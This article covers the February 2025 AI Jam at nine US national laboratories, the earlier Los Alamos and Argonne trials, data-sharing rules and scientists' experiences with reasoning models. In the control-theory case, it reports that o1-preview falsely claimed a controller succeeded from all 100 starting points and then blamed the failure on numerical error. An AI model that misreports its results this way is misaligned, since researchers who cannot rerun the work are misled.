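# The 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session at the US national laboratories, February 2025

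## The national laboratories and the two trials of 2024

The 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session, or AI Jam, was a one-day event on 28 February 2025 at which scientists at nine US Department of Energy (DOE) laboratories tried AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own research. About 1,500 people took part, according to OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”*. The laboratories wanted data on how such models performed across realistic research tasks. Argonne National Laboratory (2025), one of the hosts, called this a "first-pass proxy" for the models' potential impact on science. Two much smaller trials in the autumn of 2024, one led from Los Alamos and one at Argonne, had the same aim.

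DOE owns or funds 17 national laboratories and hires contractors to run most of them. Ten belong to its Office of Science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science*. They do mostly open research and run large facilities, such as X-ray sources and supercomputers, that outside researchers can apply to use. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. Their staff also publish a lot of open science, but much of their core work is classified, and nobody may enter a classified problem into a commercial chatbot. Of the AI Jam's nine hosts, six were Office of Science laboratories, two were NNSA laboratories (Los Alamos and Livermore), and the ninth, Idaho, reports to DOE's nuclear energy office.

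In 2024 a new kind of language model, the reasoning model, caught the laboratories' attention. It is trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers, whereas an ordinary language model starts writing its answer at once. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), the model learned in training to refine its approach, try different strategies and recognise its own mistakes. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described major trade-offs in cost and performance in return for the better reasoning.

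Until then models had improved mainly by getting bigger and training on more text, as Franck Cappello, who leads the evaluation of AI models at Argonne, noted in a set of slides a year later. The release, he wrote in *EAIRA* (Cappello, 2025), greatly changed the perception of what language models might soon accomplish. OpenAI's own figures help explain why. Its reasoning model scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, while GPT-4o, the company's standard model, scored 13%. OpenAI's most striking claim for science was that the next version performed similarly to PhD students on hard tasks in physics, chemistry and biology. But the laboratories could use only the preview, which could not browse the web or accept files.

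o1-preview was also a weak model by today's standards. It ranked second of the 71 models then tracked and now ranks 151st of 247, according to Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page. The same page lists its "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, as about 20 minutes. The best model's is now more than 17 hours. The findings of the two trials are therefore a poor guide to what a scientist would find with a current model.

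### Los Alamos and Michigan, September 2024

The Los Alamos study was unplanned. Researchers from the laboratory, which had begun a project with OpenAI on AI in the biosciences in July 2024, were meeting colleagues at the University of Michigan when o1-preview came out, and they decided to test the model instead of keeping to their agenda. *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security* (Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2024) reported the results in October.

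Almost twenty researchers took part, most of them mid-career. Each picked a meaningful technical problem in science, mathematics or security and tried to solve it with o1-preview. They received the assignment the day after the model's release and had five and a half days to submit results, though most used only three working days. The 16 challenges included fusion target design, new alloys, power grids, protein design and a set of cybersecurity puzzles. For each challenge, the researcher answered five questions on a scale from one to five.

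| Question | Meaning of 5 points | Meaning of 3 points | Pattern of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model aid novel advances? | Groundbreaking innovation | Somewhat innovative, built largely on existing ideas | Generally modest, with important exceptions |
| Does it improve productivity? | Significant and consistent gains | Adequate support, no major gain in speed | Nearly all reported a significant gain |
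| How good was the idea or solution? | Exceptional, meets all key challenges | Acceptable, with possible gaps | 80% acceptable or better, 40% strong or better |
| How strong is it as a colleague? | Post-doc | Master's student | Mostly master's or PhD student, a few undergraduate, one post-doc |
| How important is access to it? | Essential | Neutral | Essential or important for all but one |

The access question asked researchers to include the improvements they expected over the next few years, so a high score on it partly reflects optimism about future models. The productivity scores also fit poorly with some of the project descriptions. A combustion researcher reported minimal gains and found that the model often slowed the work when left unsupervised. In a project on forecasting turbulence from sparse measurements, o1-preview was slower and wordier than its predecessor.

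Pruet and colleagues wrote that their study was not "a rigorous or statistically defensible examination" of the model's usefulness, and that they had drawn up the scales without help from experts in survey design. The participants chose their own problems and marked the results themselves, and nobody worked on the same problems without the model for comparison. The 40% figure represents about six of the 16 projects. The individual cases are more informative than the scores, as Pruet and colleagues acknowledge.

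One of the clearest successes was a calculation about random vectors. To complete a proof in a recent paper, a researcher needed the expected value (the average over all random draws) of a complicated expression involving perpendicular random vectors on an n-dimensional sphere. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed some intermediate steps after several hints but never reached the full solution on their own. o1-preview solved the whole problem on its first attempt and offered other ways to derive some of the intermediate results.

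Its method relied on symmetry, which a much simpler example illustrates. If a random vector of length 1 in n dimensions is equally likely to point in every direction, the squares of its n coordinates add up to 1. No coordinate is special, so all the squares have the same expected value, which must be 1/n. The argument needs no integration. Reasoning of this kind is short once somebody has found it, and a mathematician can check each line.

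The second case concerned legacy code, old scientific programs that still give good answers but were written for ordinary processors, which carry out instructions largely one after another. The researcher asked o1-preview to translate Fortran and C++ code into PyTorch, a library that can run on graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of operations at once. After two to three minutes of interaction, the model had produced a version that ran 240 times faster and gave the same answer.

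Most of a speed-up like this 240-fold one comes from moving the work to different hardware. A competent programmer who made the same translation would have gained it too, so the benefit of using the model was that it saved the programmer's time. The 240-fold figure also comes from a simple case. The gain was smaller for Cholesky factorisation, a standard way of splitting a matrix into triangular parts. Each stage of that calculation depends on earlier ones, so a line-by-line translation leaves much of the GPU idle.

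The failure in control theory is the most instructive of the three. The task was to stabilise a system that moves away from its target, x = 0, if left alone. A controller can push the system back, but an unknown factor, b(t), multiplies every push. This factor passes through zero and switches sign over time, as cos(10t) does, so the same push can help, do nothing or make matters worse, depending on when it is applied. The researcher had solved the problem in doctoral work published in 2012, and believed that the solution was new to the models.

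Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, here V = x²/2, which is zero only at the target. If a controller makes V shrink wherever the system is, the system has to settle. GPT-4o proposed a textbook controller that works only if b(t) never changes sign. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's proof needed a gain larger than 1/|b(t)|, which is impossible for any finite gain when b(t) reaches zero. o1-preview made a cleverer choice, the Nussbaum gain, which is used when the direction in which a push acts is unknown. It then argued that the stabilising contributions to V would dominate over time, but the technique works only if that direction stays fixed. When the researcher simulated the controller with b(t) = cos(10t), the system overshot zero by larger and larger amounts.

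The researcher then asked the model to test its ideas numerically by simulating ten controllers, each from 100 random starting points. It reported that all ten had failed. Asked to explore further, it proposed another controller and claimed success from all 100 starting points. When the researcher ran the code, it diverged completely. The model's reply attributed this to numerical error and supplied a more accurate version of the program, which failed in exactly the same way. The researcher wrote that, as a colleague, o1-preview combined a post-doc's memorised knowledge with "a confused undergraduate student who lacks an understanding of the details".

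An expert who already had the answer could catch this, but others might miss such mistakes. In the project on inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers compress a small capsule of fuel, o1-preview recommended adding a heavy element to the capsule's outer layer on the grounds that stronger X-ray emission would reduce early heating of the fuel, when it would actually increase it. The researcher, who knew the field but didn't specialize in it, thought the model sounded like a professional designer and worried that such mistakes were "just wrong enough" to slip past a reader in a hurry. The researcher still rated the study a success.

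AI's usefulness seems to depend more on how quickly researchers can check its output than on how difficult the problem is. They can check a translated program, for example, by comparing its output with the original's. In a project on quantum algorithms, AI cut a day of tedious algebra to about an hour, including the time to verify the result. Pruet and colleagues concluded from that project that the gains appeared to depend strongly on how quickly a researcher could verify the output.

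### Argonne, November 2024

Argonne held its own session on 1 November 2024, seven weeks after the release of o1-preview. The session was part of a larger effort to work out how to evaluate a model as a research assistant rather than on exam questions. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method with four parts, and the November session was an early trial of the fourth.

The method starts with multiple-choice questions, which are easy to mark and test a model's knowledge. For example, Argonne researchers and their partners had used a language model to generate 4,425 questions from 885 astronomy review articles. Such tests soon become outdated, and by September 2025 Cappello judged this one almost or probably saturated, meaning the best models scored too high for the test to distinguish between them. The next step is open-response problems, where the model has to produce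 its own solution. One set in the method, SciCode, has 80 research programming problems, of which o1-preview solved 7.7%.

The other two parts use real research, because the first two don't resemble everyday laboratory work. In a lab-style experiment, one scientist gives several models an unpublished problem, while an AI specialist helps to word the prompts (the messages typed to the model). The scientist assesses each response and the team records everything. Argonne ran five of these experiments, on subjects including quantum entanglement and whether life could exist at 150°C. Cappello called this the best way to find out how useful a model is to science. But each experiment took about six hours, and the team has to repeat the work whenever better models appear.

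A field-style experiment gives up that depth for breadth. Many scientists bring their current work and ask questions in their own words, and the evaluators collect the exchanges and analyse them in bulk. The collection reflects what researchers really ask, including vague and badly worded prompts that no test-writer would set.

The November session produced 180 conversations, which the participants rated on the five criteria from the Los Alamos study. Cappello and colleagues summarised the ratings as five percentages (82, 59, 51, 50 and 21). Their labels for two of the criteria, "strength" and "productivity", seem to be swapped, so matching the percentages to the Los Alamos results by label alone would be misleading. The percentages span 61 points, so no single figure can represent what the scientists thought of the model.

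Participants' ratings are slow to gather and depend on each person's standards, so the Argonne team also tried LLM-as-a-judge, in which one large language model (LLM) scores the answers of another. They used Llama 3.3, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, to judge 125 transcripts against 29 criteria. A judge model receives a transcript and written instructions on what to look for, and returns a score for each criterion. Evaluators can then average the scores over all the transcripts to see which skills the tested model did well or badly at, without a person having to read every exchange.

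The criteria have to be concrete for this to work. In 2025, Cappello showed a rubric from a later use of the method. It breaks "data analysis and interpretation" into questions such as whether the model distinguishes correlation from causation and whether it understands how experimental error could affect a result.

It is unclear whether a language model can mark work of this kind reliably. Checking may be easier for it than answering, as a small example Cappello gave in May 2025 suggests. The AI search service Perplexity, asked how many times the letter g occurs in "strawberry", answered one. When asked to review the same wrong answer from another model, it correctly found that there is no g. Control theory is much harder than counting letters, though. A transcript of the failed stabilisation attempt would contain the right vocabulary, a sensible choice of method and a report of 100 successes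 out of 100. The researcher exposed the error by running the code, which a judge that only reads the transcript cannot do.

Cappello and colleagues presented the automatic scoring as a proof of concept, not yet a reliable measurement. Later results supported their caution. When the Argonne team applied the method to the much larger collection from the AI Jam, the average score was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the middle, and about 8.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, close to the top. The rubric may have changed along with the scale, which complicates the comparison, but either score alone would give a reader the wrong degree of confidence. Replacing the judge, GPT-4o, with OpenAI's o1 made little difference to the five-point result, which suggests that the scoring is consistent but doesn't show that it is accurate. In September 2025 Cappello still described field-style experiments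 as "just nascent", with open questions about what to record and how to use it to diagnose a model's weaknesses.

### What a larger event could add

The Los Alamos study had roughly one project per field. When o1-preview failed at control theory, nobody could tell whether it was bad at the subject or had met one unusually hard problem. Dozens of problems in each field would begin to distinguish these explanations. A larger group could also include people less enthusiastic than volunteers who drop their plans to try a new model the day after its release, and the same scientists could test several companies' models. The comparisons between models in September had been improvised, and Pruet and colleagues warned that the help given to the different models in the random-vectors project was not uniform or consistent.

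Having more participants would not be enough to establish whether the time savings were real. Participants in September estimated how long a task would have taken without the model, and one estimated that two weeks of work had taken two days. Testing such an estimate would require timing scientists as they did comparable work without the model. Experts would also have to check the plausible answers to find out how many were wrong, even with a larger collection of transcripts.

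## How the day was organised and who could use the data

The AI Jam took place at nine laboratories: Livermore and Berkeley in California, Pacific Northwest in Washington State, Los Alamos in New Mexico, Idaho National Laboratory, Argonne near Chicago, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Brookhaven in New York State and Princeton Plasma Physics in New Jersey. Staff of other DOE laboratories could attend at one of the nine, and nearly 50 people from Sandia joined the session at Los Alamos. Participants had to attend in person, although Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *National labs, industry host 'jam session' to test AI models* called the event virtual. Video links connected some of the sites, including for a panel discussion between OpenAI and researchers from four laboratories.

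### Who organised it

The laboratories, the companies and the press gave different accounts of who organised the event. Argonne National Laboratory (2025) said in its call for participation that the Department of Energy (DOE) laboratories were convening the session. OpenAI's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), published on the day, said the company and the laboratories had organised it together. The DOE's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) listed OpenAI as a co-host. Anthropic said it was proud to participate in a DOE event, and neither it nor OpenAI mentioned the other.

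The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in ‘AI Jam’ with OpenAI, Anthropic* credited OpenAI alone with organising the event, as part of a collaboration with DOE that the company had announced about a month earlier. FedScoop's *With ‘AI Jam,’ Anthropic, OpenAI pursue work at US national labs* apparently left OpenAI out at first, since the outlet updated the story the same day to note that OpenAI and other companies were also taking part.

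The dates and the division of work suggest that the laboratories convened the event and that OpenAI was their main partner. Argonne opened registration on 17 January, almost two weeks before the 30 January agreement that The Hill linked to the event. But OpenAI had been working with Los Alamos since July 2024, so it may well have helped plan the event. The laboratories registered the participants and were responsible for pooling the data. OpenAI provided training and sent staff to help on the day, at least at Brookhaven. OpenAI later described the event as "anchored" by Rick Stevens, an associate director at Argonne and one of the researchers behind the laboratory's evaluation method.

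Anthropic seems to have joined later than OpenAI. The call for participation gave dates for OpenAI's training webinars and said only that other companies might offer some too. But Anthropic already had a connection with the laboratories. In April 2024 it had begun working with the NNSA to test one of its models for nuclear security risks in a classified environment.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, met participants at Oak Ridge. Senator Bill Hagerty and Representative Chuck Fleischmann of Tennessee joined them. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," Wright said in the Department of Energy's statement, referring to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb and gave rise to the Oak Ridge laboratory. He wanted the United States to win what he called the global AI race. Brockman hoped that AI would make scientists "10 times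 or 100 times more effective" in the coming years, according to OpenAI.

A one-day trial could not test ambitions of that size, and the laboratories' own aims were more modest. Oak Ridge National Laboratory wanted its staff to gain experience with the latest models and do preparatory work for benchmark problems, which are standard tasks for comparing models. Anthropic wanted feedback to help it improve Claude, its family of models.

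### Who could take part, and how they prepared

Places were limited, and scientists had to apply. Argonne National Laboratory asked applicants for deep technical knowledge of a field related to DOE's work, previous experience with generative AI, and a research question ready to refine on the day. The question could not require confidential or sensitive information. Participants also had to share the models' outputs for use in evaluating and training models.

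The rule about experience formally excluded complete beginners. It can't have been very strict everywhere, because Ben Newton, a data scientist from Sandia who took part at Los Alamos, said he didn't use large language models much.

The ban on sensitive material limited what the AI Jam could find out about national security, one of its stated purposes. Classified work was off limits, so security questions had to come from subjects that scientists can discuss openly, such as the cybersecurity and power-grid problems that participants brought at Pacific Northwest. A good result on one of those problems would be weak evidence of how well the models would do on weapons work, because the relevant data and methods are mostly absent from the public text they learned from.

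OpenAI held two 45-minute webinars, on 6 and 20 February, to introduce the technology and explain how to structure a research question for it. Anthropic held a training session on 25 February, three days before the event.

This preparation was sensible for people who would have only a few hours with the models, but it probably biased the results slightly in the models' favour. Scientists who have just had lessons from a model's maker are likely to write better prompts than their colleagues would, and a field-style experiment should capture how researchers normally work, including their clumsy prompts.

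### Five and a half hours with the models

Berkeley Lab published a timetable for its site. The day began with a welcome at 9:00 and 15 minutes of instructions from OpenAI. Participants then worked with the models for five and a half hours, from 9:30 to noon and from 1:00 to 4:00, and had until 5:00 to write up their analysis.

Participants could work alone or in teams of two or three, where a colleague could help when the work stalled or watch how the model was doing. They could also bring other AI tools to understand the problem better or to check the supplied models' answers. Anyone who did so had to add the full record of those runs to their notes and label it clearly.

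Participants had far less time than most people had taken in the Los Alamos trial. They had about as much time as in one of Argonne's lab-style experiments, but without an AI specialist for each scientist. Most had only the webinars and whatever help was in the room.

A day of this length suits problems that a scientist can check at a computer. A scientist can run a short AI-written program before lunch to see whether it works, but can't make and test a suggested catalyst by 4:00, and can record only whether the suggestion looks plausible. The September trial had shown how misleading plausible answers could be, so the write-ups from the AI Jam are probably more trustworthy on code than on new hypotheses or experimental designs.

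The format also left open whether using a model saved time, because neither the call for participation nor the data rules included a request to time comparable work done without one.

### Which models were available where

OpenAI supplied its reasoning models to all nine sites. The main one was o3-mini, a small model it had launched in late January. Plata and Yazak's *It's Time to Jam* reports that participants at Brookhaven also had o3-mini-high (the same model set to reason for longer) and o1 pro, a version of the earlier o1 that uses more computation on each answer.

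Anthropic's model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, launched that same week. Anthropic called it a hybrid reasoning model because it could either answer quickly or reason for longer. Participants at Los Alamos had both Claude and o3-mini, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025). Berkeley gave separate instructions to anyone who wanted to use Claude. Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest also reported using models from both companies. But Plata and Yazak wrote that Anthropic had offered Claude to "several labs", and the work they described at Brookhaven involved only OpenAI's models.

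This uneven supply makes the AI Jam a poor basis for comparing the two companies. If Claude had received higher ratings on average, the reason might have been that the model was better, that the laboratories with access to it brought easier problems, or that the scientists who took the trouble to set it up were more skilled users. A fair comparison would have given both models the same problems with the same prompts, but no rule required this. Both companies have since replaced these models several times, so even a fair comparison would now be only of historical interest.

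### How many people came

The organisers planned for 1,000 participants and got considerably more. Berkeley Lab and OpenAI put the total at 1,500, LLNL's Data Science Institute (2025) at over 1,400, and Plata and Yazak at more than 1,600. The Hill reported nearly 1,000 scientists and FedScoop about 1,000, but both were writing on the day itself and probably relied on the planned number.

Figures for six of the nine sites allow a rough check. The count for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory comes from its *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025).

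| Site | Participants |
|---|---|
| Livermore | Over 300 |
| Argonne | 280 |
| Los Alamos, including Sandia staff | Nearly 250 |
| Berkeley | About 200 |
| Brookhaven | Over 120 |
| Pacific Northwest | Over 100 |
| Sum of these six sites | About 1,250 |
| Idaho, Oak Ridge and Princeton together | 150 to 350, by subtraction |

The site figures are consistent with a total attendance of 1,400, 1,500 or 1,600. Those totals would leave about 150, 250 or 350 people for Idaho, Oak Ridge and Princeton combined. That is an average of between 50 and roughly 120 per site, which is believable compared with attendance at Brookhaven and Pacific Northwest.

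The laboratories may also have counted different groups of people. The Los Alamos figure, for example, includes documentation and support staff as well as researchers, so "1,500 scientists" is slightly imprecise. The AI Jam was about 75 times the size of the Los Alamos trial.

### From a participant's notes to the final approved corpus

The laboratories wanted a record of all this work that researchers could study afterwards. The rules of engagement in Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025) set out how they would assemble it.

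Each participant had to save all their prompts, outputs, observations, analysis and notes from the session. The records had to be text that both people and computer programs could read, which would allow the kind of automatic scoring that Cappello and colleagues had tried after Argonne's session in November 2024.

Participants then reviewed their own records and could remove anything they had entered by mistake, such as sensitive information or details that identified them. They decided what to share, although the rules encouraged them to share as much as possible. The result was the "user reviewed corpus". Under the rules, information identifying participants would also be kept separate from individual entries.

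After the records from all nine sites were combined, laboratory leaders used technical tools to help check the collection for sensitive or inappropriate material. They had to consider the entries together as well as one by one, because harmless facts from different participants can add up to a sensitive one that no participant could have spotted in their own notes. For example, if one scientist mentioned a material, another a temperature and a third a piece of equipment, a reader who saw all three might work out what a laboratory was building.

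The version that passed this check, the "laboratory reviewed corpus", went to the participants, the laboratories and the companies. Each company then reviewed the sessions that used its technology and flagged anything it thought the laboratories should remove or redact. The remaining material formed the final approved corpus.

These reviews could redact a passage from the shared collection, but only after the participant had sent it to a company's model, and the rules of engagement don't cover the companies' own logs. The only reliable protection was not to type sensitive information at all, which is probably why the entry conditions were so firm about it.

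The rules also don't specify the grounds on which a company could ask for a removal, or who would decide if a laboratory objected. A company could therefore have flagged an embarrassing failure as well as a trade secret, though there is no evidence that either company did so. Participants could also leave out a session that had gone badly or one in which they had asked a foolish question. Error rates calculated from the approved corpus may therefore differ from those on the day, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

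### What the companies gained and what the public could learn

Both the laboratories and the companies could use the final approved corpus for research and to develop, train and evaluate models. The corpus was valuable to the companies because it contained working scientists' questions on current problems, often with an expert's comments on what the model had got wrong, and such text is scarce on the public internet. The laboratories also benefited because some were developing their own models. Argonne's work on evaluation, for instance, was part of AuroraGPT, its project to build a language model for science.

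As written, the permission to train covers the whole corpus, with no exception for a competitor's outputs, so Anthropic and OpenAI could apparently have trained on answers from each other's models.

Allowing both training and evaluation makes it harder to reuse the questions as a test. If a company trains a new model on the corpus and the laboratories then test it with the same questions, the model may score well only because it was trained on the answers. The usual remedy is to keep some questions out of training, but the rules of engagement don't provide for this. That could make it harder for Oak Ridge to develop benchmark problems from such sessions, as it hopes to do, although the laboratories could still write new problems modelled on the old ones.

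The laboratories could add to the corpus and share it with the participants in later AI Jams, including any new companies that joined. They were not allowed to share it with anyone else, so university researchers, for example, could not check the laboratories' conclusions against the transcripts. Caution was reasonable because the records contained unpublished research ideas and the laboratories could not be certain that their reviews had caught every sensitive detail, but the rules made no provision for giving outsiders even a small cleared sample.

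For a limited number of months, publications based on the corpus needed review by both the laboratories and the companies. Argonne National Laboratory listed the number of months as still "to-be-determined". A publication could link a result to a particular model only if every participating company agreed, case by case. OpenAI, for example, could have stopped the laboratories from naming Anthropic's Claude in a published result.

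A company would have good reason to want anonymity. Scientists were putting Claude 3.7 Sonnet through difficult, uncontrolled tests within days of its release, and a headline about its failures could have done real damage on thin evidence. The promise of anonymity may have made both companies more willing to take part, though neither has said so. It may also have led to more candid notes. But readers outside the programme were worse off, because a published error rate is of little use to a scientist choosing between two models if the publication can't identify which model made the errors.

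In practice the laboratories did publish some remarks about named models. Plata and Yazak identified the OpenAI models used at Brookhaven and quoted named scientists on the mistakes the models had made. Perhaps OpenAI had agreed to this, or perhaps the laboratories applied the rule only to formal results and not to news features. If the second explanation is right, the laboratories could, oddly, publish anecdotes about a model freely but needed the consent of both its maker and its maker's competitor to publish systematic findings about it.

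OpenAI and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory both promised a follow-up report on the findings. If the report used the final approved corpus during the review period, the companies would see it before the public did.

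## What the participants reported

OpenAI counted 1,500 scientists, more than 4,000 research questions and more than 20,000 prompts at the AI Jam. On average, each person worked on about 2.7 questions and sent 13 prompts, or five per question. Each person therefore sent roughly one prompt every 25 minutes over the five and a half hours in Berkeley's timetable. Participants spent some of that time waiting, since o1 pro could take minutes to answer, but they probably spent much of the day reading and checking the answers.

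These totals measure activity, and OpenAI's summary gives no success or error rates. It lists subjects such as natural pesticides, grid cybersecurity and nuclear forensics but reports no results in any of them. It also doesn't mention Anthropic, so it is unclear whether the totals include work with Claude.

Judging by the laboratories' pooled records, including Claude would make little difference. Cappello and colleagues presented the main quantitative analysis of the February data in September 2025. They counted more than 2,800 problems and 15,000 assessed responses, and tallied the models named in the records.

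| Model in the record | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 2,139 | 34% |
| OpenAI o3-mini-high | 1,390 | 22% |
| OpenAI o1 pro | 1,189 | 19% |
| Claude, all versions | 370 | 6% |
| Unclear | 380 | 6% |
| Everything else, mostly other OpenAI models | 860 | 14% |

The 6,328 entries match neither the number of problems nor the number of responses, so one entry may cover several prompts. Two entries are for a Google model, which participants must have added themselves, as Argonne National Laboratory's rules allowed.

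OpenAI's totals are higher than Argonne's by about 40% for questions and a third for prompts. OpenAI and Argonne may have counted differently, or participants may have held back some of their records. Record-keeping or working habits also seem to have varied between sites. Argonne's scientists contributed 720 problems with about 3.5 prompts each, while the other sites averaged about six prompts per problem.

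Outsiders can't read the transcripts, so they depend on what the laboratories and participants chose to publish. Eight named scientists, seven of whom work at Brookhaven, described a task and how it went in some detail.

### Writing code

Russell Bent, an applied mathematician at Los Alamos, had one of the smoothest sessions. He wanted code for models of natural gas flow in pipelines, written as optimisation problems, in which a computer searches for the best way to run a system within its physical limits. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the AI produced code that he could integrate directly into his existing software. He planned to compare its results with those from other implementations he had written himself, but the laboratory's article doesn't include the outcome.

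At Brookhaven, Milinda Abeykoon wanted to get more information from X-ray measurements at the laboratory's synchrotron, a machine that produces very bright X-rays. His instrument records the pattern of X-rays scattered by a sample, and he can place the detector between 200 and 3,500 millimetres from the sample. For example, a detector that extends 200 millimetres from the beam would catch scattering angles of up to 45 degrees at the nearest position but only about 3 degrees at the farthest. The farthest position, however, spreads the peaks out and shows them more sharply.

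Abeykoon wanted to use a few measurements to simulate a pattern with both a wide range and sharp peaks. With the model's help, he wrote a script that uses data from known distances to estimate the data at any chosen distance. He told Plata and Yazak that the first results were promising but the script still needed refinement and testing on synthetic and real data. He could test it by leaving out the data from one measured distance and checking whether the script reproduces them. Sharp detail at wide angles would be harder to check, because no single detector position in the example records it.

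Paul Baity, also at Brookhaven, had much more trouble extending G4CMP, an open-source program that simulates how vibrations and electric charges travel through silicon and other materials. He wanted to add quasiparticles, which are disturbances in a material that physicists can treat as particles. The model quickly wrote the files defining the new particle but gave it the wrong spin, a basic quantum property. It then couldn't identify which of the program's other files should use the new definitions. Baity pointed it to the right ones and spent essentially the rest of the day fixing errors.

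He got code for the interactions he wanted to simulate, but concluded that for moderately complex code, getting the prompts right probably took as much time as the model saved. He found the model useful for bare-bones code and for fixing minor errors.

Newer tools address part of this problem. *Evaluation of AI Model Scientific Skills* (Cappello, Getty and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents, which combine a language model with software that opens a project's files, runs the program and sends any errors back to the model for correction. Baity did much of that work by hand, so his experience is a poor guide to how long the same job would take today.

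Dean Hidas, who works on the synchrotron's magnets, was impressed by the models' ability to write useful tools. He then gave them related mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. He said that some of the help could save him a lot of time, but that the results varied between models and that they still couldn't solve the more difficult problems in his work.

### An exact solution in theoretical physics

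Weiguo Yin, a theoretical physicist at Brookhaven who had doubted that AI could do much in his field, reported the most striking success. He first tested o3-mini-high on mathematics it could not have seen, from a paper he had submitted to a journal 17 days before the AI Jam. *Site-decorated model for unconventional frustrated magnets* (Yin, 2025) describes a row of magnetic atoms, each pointing up or down, with a second atom attached to each one.

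In a magnetic field, the row can reverse direction at a particular temperature. The reversal depends on three quantities: the field's pull on the atoms in the row (x), its pull on the attached atoms (y) and the coupling between the two kinds (z), each relative to the thermal energy at that temperature. One way to write the condition is:

e^(2x) = cosh(y − z) / cosh(y + z)

Since tanh x = (e^(2x) − 1) / (e^(2x) + 1), substituting the first expression and applying the standard identities for cosh gives:

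tanh x = −tanh y × tanh z

o3-mini-high derived this simpler relation, written as a ratio, and Yin used the model's form in the published paper. He took the difference from his own equation as proof that the AI "did its own math". It is good evidence that the model wasn't copying, but weaker evidence of deep insight, because the derivation uses only textbook identities.

Yin also used the AI model to work on the one-dimensional frustrated Potts model. *Exact Solution of the Frustrated Potts Model with Next-Nearest-Neighbor Interactions* (Yin, 2025) gives the solution. The Potts model is a long row of sites, each in one of q states. A site interacts with its neighbour with strength J₁ and with the site two places away with strength J₂. The row is "frustrated" when no arrangement can satisfy both interactions. Physicists solved the two-state version exactly in the 1960s, but even the three-state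 version had remained unsolved.

The usual method builds the row one site at a time. Each new site interacts with the previous two, which can be in q² combinations of states, so the calculation requires a q² × q² table of numbers called a transfer matrix. The matrix is 4 × 4 for two states, 9 × 9 for three and 100 × 100 for ten. Its largest eigenvalue is the factor by which a weighted count of all possible arrangements grows with each added site, and it determines the properties of a very long row.

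Symmetry makes the problem much smaller. The energy depends only on whether sites match, so we need to track only whether the last two are equal or different. In the table below, a is the statistical weight of a match between neighbours and b is the weight of a match two places apart.

| Last two sites | New site | New last two sites | Choices | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Matches both | Equal | 1 | ab |
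| Equal | Matches neither | Different | q − 1 | 1 |
| Different | Matches the last | Equal | 1 | a |
| Different | Matches the one before it | Different | 1 | b |
| Different | Matches neither | Different | q − 2 | 1 |

These five cases fill a 2 × 2 matrix however many states there are, and the quadratic formula gives its largest eigenvalue. The table simplifies the reduction, which Yin proved more formally.

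o3-mini-high used symmetry to solve the three-state case in a day, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Physicist Teams with AI to Solve a Decades-old Physics Maze*. The model often made mistakes, which Yin had to spot quickly. He then saw a pattern in the two- and three-state solutions and proved the result for any number of states. He also showed that the frustrated row is equivalent to a simpler one in which J₂ couples neighbours and J₁ acts like a magnetic field.

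Brookhaven National Laboratory called this the first paper to emerge from the AI Jam, but did not specify in its account whether the day in question was 28 February. The argument is easy to check, like the random-vector calculation in the Los Alamos trial. Yin said he dared to try the three-state case because of the AI's speed, though nobody can know whether he would have solved it alone.

### Questions that stayed open

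Chuntian Cao and Deyu Lu, also at Brookhaven, tried to improve simulations of how water scatters X-rays. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a common simplification treats each atom's electrons as a round cloud, but in a water molecule the electrons shift towards the oxygen atom. Cao and Lu wanted to see whether more detail about the electrons' positions would make the simulations match experimental results better.

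The model explained the general procedure and produced single-atom scattering values that agreed with those in databases. But few earlier studies had covered the new step, and Cao told Plata and Yazak that the model "touched this topic but did not really solve it". She called the attempt partially workable and wasn't too disappointed, because nobody had solved the problem before. At another AI Jam she might bring coding questions instead.

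Kuan-Chieh Hsu asked the model for new solutions to an existing computing performance problem without giving it any data, and he didn't achieve his goal. The model may have lacked the ability, but a human consultant would also struggle to explain why a program was slow without seeing any measurements. Hsu thought that prompt wording still mattered a great deal and that the models saved time on small, well-defined tasks.

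Yin's problem was new, like Cao's and Hsu's, and AI still helped him, so it could help with more than routine work. But his problem had an exact mathematical structure, and he could tell quickly when a step was wrong.

### Finding and summarising literature

Participants were fairly positive about using the models to get an overview of a subject. Before asking for code, Bent asked a model to summarise the ways researchers formulate gas-network problems, and it correctly identified many of them. Hsu thought the model did "super well" at collecting and summarising information.

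Liguo Wang, who runs scientific operations at Brookhaven's centre for imaging biological molecules, said the models lacked information on some publications his team asked about, but also raised points the team hadn't initially considered. Kipton Barros, a theoretical physicist at Los Alamos, valued AI as a quick way to learn about fields outside his own. He was still concerned about the reliability of the output, although he thought recent reasoning abilities were improving it.

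A separate test at Argonne found a similar gap in the literature. Researchers there gave o1 pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both used at the AI Jam, a problem about air flowing through a wind tunnel at close to the speed of sound. The flow can form a shock, a sudden jump in speed and density, which ordinary numerical methods handle badly. Specialists use "upwinding", which takes information from upstream, and in this problem they apply it to the density.

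The expert quoted by Cappello and colleagues praised the models' discussion of the problem and said a PhD student would have earned good grades for it. However, neither model found the relevant paper by David Keyes, the mathematician who had supplied the problem, or wrote a script that would handle the shock correctly.

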